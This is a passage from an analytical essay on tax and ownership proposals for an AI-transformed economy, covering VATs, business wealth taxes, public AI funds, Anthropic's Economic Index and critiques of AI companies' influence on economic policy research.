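Korinek and Lockwood propose collecting their AI taxes through a value-added tax (VAT) in countries that have one. Of the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, only the United States has no national VAT.

Under a 10% value-added tax (VAT), an AI company that sells $100 of services to a travel agency adds $10 of tax. The agency sells a $250 holiday to a family and adds $25 of tax, but it subtracts the $10 it has already paid and sends the government $15. The government receives $25 in total, which is 10% of the holiday's $250 price, and the agency has no tax reason to use less AI. A VAT therefore automatically exempts business use of AI while still collecting money when the business sells to a household.

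Horton, the MIT economist on Anthropic's Council, told the company that VATs are "non-distortionary and to an extent, self-enforcing". In the example, the agency can reclaim its $10 only with an invoice from the AI company, which gives the tax authority a record of the sale. This check doesn't work for the final sale to the family, who have nothing to reclaim and might agree to pay in cash. Anthropic adds that the invoices would show governments in detail how businesses trade with each other, which would be useful in a fast-changing economy.

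Horton's first claim is too strong for today's economy. Korinek and Lockwood prove that, in their model, a constant 25% consumption tax has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% levy on existing wealth. The consumption tax doesn't discourage saving, because it taxes spending at the same rate now or later, but it reduces the reward for working, as an income tax does. Horton's claim would become truer as work became a smaller part of the economy.

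Critics usually object that VATs take a larger share of income from poorer households, which spend most of what they earn. With a 10% VAT, a family that earns $30,000 and spends about all of it pays roughly $3,000, or 10% of its income. A family that earns $300,000 and spends half pays $15,000, or 5%. If the government sent every family $3,000, the first would roughly break even and the second would pay a net 4% of its income.

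Korinek and Lockwood make this reply in general terms, arguing that what matters is the whole system of taxes and transfers. They also suggest taxing each household's income minus its savings at progressive rates. Dynan and colleagues mention a VAT that exempts moderate spending, so that it falls mainly on people with a lot of capital. The objection is therefore about design, but it is serious because Congress could pass the tax and later cut the payments. None of these versions taxes wealth that its owners never spend.

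Some opponents of special AI taxes also favor taxing consumption. The Tax Foundation considers the shift justified whatever happens with AI, and the Cato Institute (2026) sees it as the better way to tax millionaires and billionaires. Weinzierl thinks it would be a modest change, because Americans can already deduct many kinds of saving from their taxable income.

Given that support, it's odd that Anthropic leaves consumption taxes until Tier 3. US unemployment was above 14% in every year from 1931 to 1940, so Tier 3 means something worse than the Great Depression. That would be a bad time to start building a national tax system or to raise prices for people without jobs. Korinek and Lockwood want governments to strengthen consumption taxes now.

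### Gamage's business taxes

Gamage, a tax law professor at the University of Missouri, wants to fix the taxes that companies already pay before adding a new one. According to Anthropic, he would start with the "partnership gap". An ordinary US corporation pays a 21% federal tax on its profits, and its shareholders pay tax again on their dividends. In a partnership, only the partners pay tax on the profits, so a large business can avoid a layer of tax by choosing that legal form.

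His other main target is profit shifting, which is easier for companies whose most valuable assets are software and patents. Suppose an AI company makes $100 million in profit worldwide, but a subsidiary in a tax haven owns its software and charges the parent $60 million to use it, so the parent reports only $40 million. Gamage wants governments to use worldwide combined reporting, which treats the parent and its subsidiaries as one business, and then divide the combined profit according to where the customers are. A US state with 10% of the company's sales would tax $10 million of the profit, wherever the software was held.

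In *A Revenue Analysis of Worldwide Combined Reporting in the States*, Davis, Gardner and Mazerov (2025) estimated that state corporate income tax revenue would rise by 14% if every state with such a tax adopted combined reporting. But foreign governments may object. A press release in a California State Assembly file shows that in 1987 the British Treasury kept its powers to withdraw tax credits from US parent companies based in states that taxed worldwide income. Frieden and Lindholm, of the business group Council On State Taxation, argue that lawmakers should judge such proposals alongside everything else states charge businesses.

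These reforms do not depend on any forecast about AI. In *Winter Is Coming*, Gamage and Shanske (2025) warned states about revenue losses from federal policy and tariffs, so Anthropic had good reason to list the reforms as suited to nearly any scenario.

Gamage's bolder idea is to tax the wealth of businesses at a low rate, alongside the income tax. Companies can manipulate their reported income, and governments struggle to value assets, but he argues that "using both makes the system harder to avoid". For example, a company worth $10 billion that reports no profit pays no income tax, but at a hypothetical wealth tax rate of 0.2% it would owe $20 million. He compares the two taxes to an investment manager's fees, which combine a small annual charge for looking after the money with a share of the gains.

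Valuing the companies would be difficult. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, writing about a proposed wealth tax in California, cites a survey in which 68% of private US firms prepared their accounts under standard rules and 60% of those had them audited, or about 41% of all the firms. Listed companies are easier to value because they have a market price, and many of the largest AI companies are either listed or on their way to listing.

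The Cato Institute warns that wealth taxes drive capital away and raise little money, and doubts that a federal one would be legal. The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. If a wealth tax counts as direct, a state with half as much wealth per person as another would need twice the tax rate. Gamage and Shanske (2026) examine how courts classify taxes and apply this rule. States could avoid the rule by levying the tax themselves. If they divided a company's wealth among themselves according to where its customers are, the company could not escape the tax by moving its headquarters.

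The June 2026 framework includes neither the business wealth tax nor Gamage's corporate reforms. Anthropic instead proposes considering a higher capital gains tax, which was not among its nine categories in October. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei has also suggested that a universal basic income could be funded through a higher capital gains tax or taxes on "relevant companies".

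Investors owe capital gains tax only when they sell, so the owners of a growing company can get richer for decades before they owe the tax. Dynan and colleagues assume that this deferral and the favorable treatment of inherited assets cut the effective rate for the top fifth to about 9%. Raising the official rate without fixing these rules would give investors even more reason not to sell.

### The AI Bond and public wealth funds

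A government could also own part of the AI industry. Casey, Rockall and Roy proposed a version of this for Britain, called the AI Bond, in a piece for the think tank Centre for British Progress. According to Anthropic, the bond would ensure enough investment in the "AI stack", the layers of technology that AI depends on, and spread the returns across the country. They worried that AI research jobs would cluster in a few cities such as London.

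Britain has since opened a state fund that addresses the investment half of the AI Bond proposal, though there is no evidence that the proposal inspired it. The fund, Sovereign AI, launched on 16 April 2026 (Kendall, *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, 2026). *From investment to sovereignty* (Sovereign AI, 2026) describes it as £500 million for backing British AI founders, or about £7 for each person in the country. Its stated mission is to help companies start and grow in Britain, not to share the returns.

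The Institute for the Future of Work, whose co-director Anna Thomas spoke at the London symposium, thinks Britain needs a different model from the public ownership that American politicians are debating. It is concerned about AI companies training models on what workers know, because nobody can take that knowledge back. It wants workers to have a say in how companies use their work, and it wants firms to protect themselves by contract.

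The general case for a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, is that it works as insurance. If AI falls short of expectations, the fund earns little, but wages and the taxes on them hold up. If AI takes over most work, wage taxes fall, but the fund's shares gain value. Dynan and colleagues add that companies work hard to reduce their taxes but have strong reasons to pay their shareholders, and that a later Congress would find it harder to sell off a fund than to cut a tax rate.

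They also list many difficulties:

- If the government borrows to buy the shares, it is betting with borrowed money.
- If it takes shares only from AI companies, it has to define an AI company.
- If it waits until companies list on the stock market, early investors may already have taken much of the gain.
- If it invests earlier, it risks embarrassing losses.
- Politicians might use the fund to reward friends or steer companies.

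The price a fund pays is the most important of these. If share prices already reflect high hopes for AI, the fund makes an unusual profit only if AI does better than expected. Thomson Reuters describes a 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would avoid the purchase by making AI companies pay a tax in their own shares. The bill would also make them separate from any non-AI business within 90 days, which shows how hard it is to define an AI company.

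The Tax Foundation argues in Fortune for relying on existing taxes. Loudoun County, Virginia, lowered residents' taxes in 2025 partly because its data centers paid so much property tax. This works well for a county with many data centers, but most places have none.

### AI shares for the public

Anthropic puts AI wealth funds in Tier 3, again only as a candidate. But its main Tier 1 measure, the investment accounts, also involves ownership. The federal government already seeds such accounts for newborns, and Anthropic would extend them first to young adults and workers in jobs exposed to AI. Shares in AI companies could provide part of the money. Account holders could withdraw money for retraining, moving or getting a credential.

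Anthropic says these accounts must start before the disruption is visible because they grow slowly. At a 5% annual return, $1,000 becomes about $1,280 after five years and $4,320 after 30. If Amodei's five-year warning is right, the accounts will barely help the first people who lose their jobs. Anthropic admits that those people would need other support.

The same argument applies to a wealth fund, which also has to buy early to gain much. Korinek and Lockwood list both funds and broad individual ownership as steps to take before AI displaces much labor. Dynan and colleagues suggest that modest public purchases could start now, or begin automatically once capital's share of income passes a set level. They worry that if the government waits, the people who profit from AI may become powerful enough to block the policy. Anthropic doesn't explain why it puts accounts in Tier 1 and funds in Tier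 3.

The framework also doesn't say whose shares would go into the accounts. It declares that Anthropic is "ready and willing to pay our fair share" and that AI companies with transformative returns must ensure that others benefit. Windfall Trust criticized the plan for ultimately relying on government money. Anthropic had not promised to give shares to the public when it lists on the stock market, and Windfall Trust wrote that doing so would reveal whether the document was a "credible commitment or cheap talk".

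I think the criticism is fair. Anthropic did announce $350 million for research and fellowships alongside the framework, but that was less than 0.04% of the company's value, which Fortune put at $965 billion that week. Anthropic gives up little by supporting a tax that may never be needed, whereas a promise of shares would bind it. Still, if Anthropic gave away 1% of its shares at that price, each American would get only about $28.

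## Anthropic's usage data and the criticism of company-run policy forums

Many of these proposals would take effect only after people had begun losing jobs to AI, so governments need a way to detect those losses. Anthropic's contribution is the Economic Index. McCrory presented its latest figures in London, and the company opened its October 2025 paper with them.

### How the Index works

Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, using a million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A tool called Clio, which itself runs on Claude, analyzes the conversations and gives the researchers only grouped results. To protect privacy, they leave out any task that appears in fewer than 15 conversations or comes from fewer than five accounts.

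Clio matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations by their tasks. O*NET has nearly 20,000 task statements, so Clio arranges them in a tree and works down from broad groups to a single task. For example, Clio might file a request to fix a crashing program under "modify existing software to correct errors", which counts towards computing occupations.

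Clio also classifies how the user worked with Claude. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) counts two patterns as automation. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth, and in a "feedback loop", Claude does the task and the user comments on the result. In augmentation, the user asks Claude for explanations, develops something with it, or asks it to check their work.

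The two can be hard to tell apart. Anthropic's example of a feedback loop is a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. Many people would call that working on an email together.

### The shift towards automation

In the first sample, from December 2024 and January 2025, 57% of use was augmentation and 43% was automation. Appel and colleagues published new figures on 15 September 2025, at about the time of the Washington meeting. Directive conversations had risen from 27% to 39% of the total, and automation had overtaken augmentation for the first time. For businesses that connect their own software to Claude, the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) puts automation at 77% of use and augmentation at only 12%.

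Anthropic expected this trend to accelerate when it published its policy ideas in October. But the evidence for it was weakened by the researchers' switch to a newer Claude model to classify the conversations. Automation's share was 49% with the new model and 45% with the old one on the same conversations. Directive use had clearly risen with either model, but automation may have overtaken augmentation only because the model changed.

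In its next report, in January 2026, Anthropic found that augmentation had grown to just over half of conversations on Claude.ai, although business use was still mostly automated. Appel and colleagues had also found that countries with more Claude use per person tended to delegate less, even after allowing for differences in the tasks. That doesn't fit the simple idea that people hand over more work as they get used to AI.

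Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the most recent, suggests that the chat figures are hard to interpret because people increasingly delegate long tasks through other products, such as Claude Code. Producing a blog post or article typically takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat but a single human prompt in Claude Code. On a five-point scale of how much Claude decides for itself, Claude Code sessions score 0.37 points higher than chats on average. The report's main text gives no overall split between automation and augmentation, so it does not extend the earlier series.

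Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 users and linked their answers to how they used Claude. One in ten thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, and over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%. The people who delegated the most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and prospects. However, about 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women. Their optimism is therefore weak evidence of how a clerk, for example, will fare when an employer buys the same technology.

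### What usage data cannot show

Handa and colleagues acknowledged that they were describing a single platform and could not see what people did with Claude's answers. They also could not tell who was asking. Clio would match a conversation about nutrition to a dietitian's task whether it came from a dietitian or from someone trying to lose weight. O*NET's fixed list leaves out kinds of work that AI might create. Each conversation also counts once, regardless of how much time it saves.

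A more serious gap concerns what employers do. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time, told the Washington Post that usage data cannot show whether an AI agent is about to replace a worker (Tiku, 2026, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*). To find out, she said, researchers would have to watch a company redesign its workflow.

If an insurer used Claude to process claims, the Index could count thousands of automated tasks but could not show whether the insurer had laid off its claims clerks, stopped hiring new ones or cleared a backlog. A clerk who had never used Claude would not appear in the data.

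Even a perfect count of automation and augmentation would not show who gains and who loses. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) describes a forum at which the economist Jason Furman asked McCrory whether a model that replaced Furman's research assistant would be augmentation or displacement. McCrory said it would be both, since the model would help Furman and displace the assistant.

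Anthropic accepts that "usage data only carries so much information" and has started to collect other kinds. For *Working with AI* (2026), published in November, Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, which is consistent with McCrory's earlier finding about young workers. These interviews are much closer to what Mishkin wanted. But the sample included only Claude users, and people talking to a supplier about their own employer may not be frank about job cuts.

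### Who sets the agenda

Hosting a policy forum gives a company influence over more than the data. The critics quoted below were discussing AI companies' research and policy work in general, not the Georgetown and LSE meetings, but several of their points apply to both meetings.

A company that hosts a policy forum chooses the questions. In its call for proposals, Anthropic asked how to speed up the adoption of AI and spread its benefits rapidly across all sectors. It did not ask whether governments should slow deployment or how workers could gain more bargaining power. Applicants could raise either subject, but people competing for a place have good reason to stick to the listed questions.

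The Economic Security Project has different priorities, and its *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition* (2026) calls for limits on workplace surveillance and rules for algorithms that set pay and schedules. It also suggests considering a four-day week and raises antitrust questions about investment deals between AI developers and the companies that supply their computing power. None of these ideas appears among Anthropic's nine categories.

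Mishkin's other complaint may help explain the difference. She told Tiku that AI companies sometimes focus on a future in which every worker gets automated, and focus less on how AI could make jobs worse or give employers permission to restructure. Anthropic arranged its policy ideas by how many people might lose jobs or pay, which doesn't easily accommodate a warehouse worker who keeps a job but has an algorithm setting the schedule.

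Permitting reform is the clearest case of Anthropic's own interests entering the October 2025 paper. It was the only one of the nine categories that Anthropic presented as its own established position, one it had "consistently advocated". The company wants governments to approve data centers, power plants and transmission lines faster. State reviews can extend the construction of a new transmission line to ten years or more, and a new power plant typically waits four to six years for approval to connect to the grid. Anthropic suggested that federal agencies analyze the environmental effects of common types of project in advance so that they could review each project faster.

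Anthropic argued that faster permits would create jobs where companies build AI infrastructure. Faster permits may well be good policy, but they would do little for the insurer's clerk unless the clerk could move into one of those jobs. Anthropic also left household electricity bills out of its case. Economic Security Project cites a calculation that residential electricity prices rose 10% between 2022 and 2024, compared with 3% for commercial users, a group that includes data centers.

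Still, a company that wanted only to promote its own interests would be unlikely to have included taxes on compute and tokens. In June 2026 Anthropic went further and supported measures to control how fast firms displace workers. The order of the measures is less flattering, because permits, which would help Anthropic now, were proposed for nearly any scenario, while the token taxes and the limits on displacement would wait for serious disruption.

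### Who gets invited and paid

Honoraria like Anthropic's are normal at conferences, and without travel support the meetings would have favored people whose employers could cover the trip. The greater risk is that a company invites only people who will be useful to it. Even an unpaid speaker gains access to policymakers, which may be worth more to a think tank than the fee.

Georgetown and LSE provided some protection by co-hosting, and the views on offer were mixed. American Compass wants to take money away from colleges, while Mercatus prefers tax changes that leave training decisions to firms. Anna Thomas, who took part in London, came from an institute that wants workers to have a say in how companies use their work, so the question missing from the call may have come up there anyway. But Anthropic did not explain in the call who would judge the proposals. The co-hosting was a real check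 on Anthropic only if the universities helped to choose them, rather than mainly supplying rooms and a respected name.

The separate Futures Forum at Union Station was more openly promotional. TIME described it as an "advertisement" for Anthropic's technology and its "self-proclaimed good intentions". Over 500 people came, including State Department staff and think tank researchers, and the company displayed a Claude-run vending machine in the lobby. The invited economists still disagreed. Andrew Johnston, of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, doubted that AI was effective enough to be a severe short-term threat to workers. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, worried that a recession could speed up job losses from AI. Amodei said government would have to reduce the harm but that he didn't quite know how.

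TIME's verdict should not be applied to the Georgetown symposium, a smaller event built around policy proposals. But the forum TIME judged shows that an event can include disagreement on stage and still serve as advertising, because hosting critics can make a company look more trustworthy.

### Economists who join the companies

According to Hendrick, Korinek had advised Anthropic without pay so that he could stay independent. He and Chad Jones, another economics professor, joined the company in 2026, while Google hired Alexander Imas. All three are on leave from their universities.

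People who are unpaid can still be influenced by the prospect of a job. Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, told Tiku that most people on the floor of his former office at MIT had some idea of a future working for Anthropic. He thought knowing the companies were hiring could restrict what researchers study and recommend. If so, the effect reaches people who never take the company's money, and no disclosure rule would reveal it.

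Korinek's work on AI taxes shows how hard this is to judge. The token tax that he and Lockwood favor would exempt businesses, which probably provide most of Anthropic's revenue, so a suspicious reader could see the exemption as favoring the company. But value-added taxes spare business purchases for the same economic reason, and economists supported that design long before AI companies sold tokens.

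Molly Kinder, a former Brookings researcher who now runs an organization focused on AI and work, was more hopeful about the new hires. She expected them to push their employers to release more data, and said Anthropic had already shared its usage data openly. But she worried that few experts both understand the technology and have the public's trust, so it would be a loss if these three could no longer speak freely.

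Brad Carson, a former president of the University of Tulsa, was blunter, saying that Exxon would not let its employees write whatever they wanted about climate change and that he expected the same of AI companies. He said former academics had sent him policy papers that their new tech employers would not let them publish. He didn't name the firms, so it is unclear whether Anthropic was one of them. Carson has no obvious reason to attack Anthropic, since he chairs a political fund that it backs.

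Clark had defended the company's research on the podcast Odd Lots in May, before the article appeared. He said it gives the world better data, including when the results make AI look bad. Some evidence supports this. In October, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) reported in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior positions made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. By August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. These findings must have been uncomfortable for Anthropic to publish after Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs.

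### When research becomes advocacy

The most detailed accusation of this kind concerns OpenAI. In December 2025 WIRED reported that it had become more cautious about publishing research on AI's economic harms, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left, including Tom Cunningham. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), Cunningham wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm".

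Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, who is known for damage control. This does not prove interference, but it put the executive responsible for OpenAI's public position in charge of the person responsible for its economic findings.

OpenAI denied suppressing research. Spokesperson Rob Friedlander said the company had expanded the work since hiring Chatterji and that the team analyzed disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but added that it was "not just a research institution" and was expected to take responsibility for outcomes. Friedlander's answer doesn't settle the main complaint, since a larger team can still hold back its worst findings. Kwon came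 close to conceding that OpenAI weighs more than accuracy when it decides what to publish.

These allegations are about OpenAI, and Anthropic's incentives are different. Anthropic already tells the public that AI will disrupt work, so bad news about jobs supports its message. A better test of whether it will publish inconvenient results is a finding that AI has had little effect, and McCrory published one when he reported no material rise in unemployment. A critic could still say that this finding suits a company that sells AI to employers. Because critics can find a motive for any result, it is more useful to ask what outsiders can check. They can download the Index's grouped data, which Heck, in Axios' *Anthropic data shows uneven AI adoption* (2025), called one way of living up to the company's value of transparency. But they cannot read the conversations to check Clio's classifications,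 or know which studies Anthropic decided not to publish.

### The charge of exaggeration

Some of Anthropic's opponents think it talks about harm too much. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused it of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it frightens people to get rules that favor it. When the program began, Albergotti reported a similar complaint that Anthropic used AI safety and regulation to consolidate power and raise its valuation.

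The charge doesn't fit most of the labor proposals well, because wage insurance and longer unemployment benefits would not keep a competitor out of the market. The charge is more plausible for safety rules, because complying with them can cost a small company relatively more than a large one. The point about valuation is harder to dismiss, because Amodei's forecast of job losses is also a claim about how capable Anthropic's product will be.

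Amodei probably believes his warning, since many of his employees expect something similar. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues surveyed Anthropic staff and US adults for *The AI expectations gap* (2026). More than half of the staff thought AI could do at least 80% of their current job by 2030, compared with 5% of US workers. The staff may know more about what is coming, but a company also tends to attract people who believe in its product. Either way, the hosts of the symposia expected a very different future than most of the workers under discussion did.

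Anthropic's economists are more cautious than Amodei. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models the US economy in 2030. Unemployment stays within its historical range even if AI roughly doubles the normal rate of growth, but knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer in the scenarios where growth is faster than any in history.

The alarm extends beyond AI companies. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a July statement, supported by sixteen Nobel laureates, warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and far faster. Korinek was one of the statement's four organizers, so it was not wholly independent of Anthropic. Another organizer, Cunningham, had left OpenAI complaining that its research was turning into advocacy.
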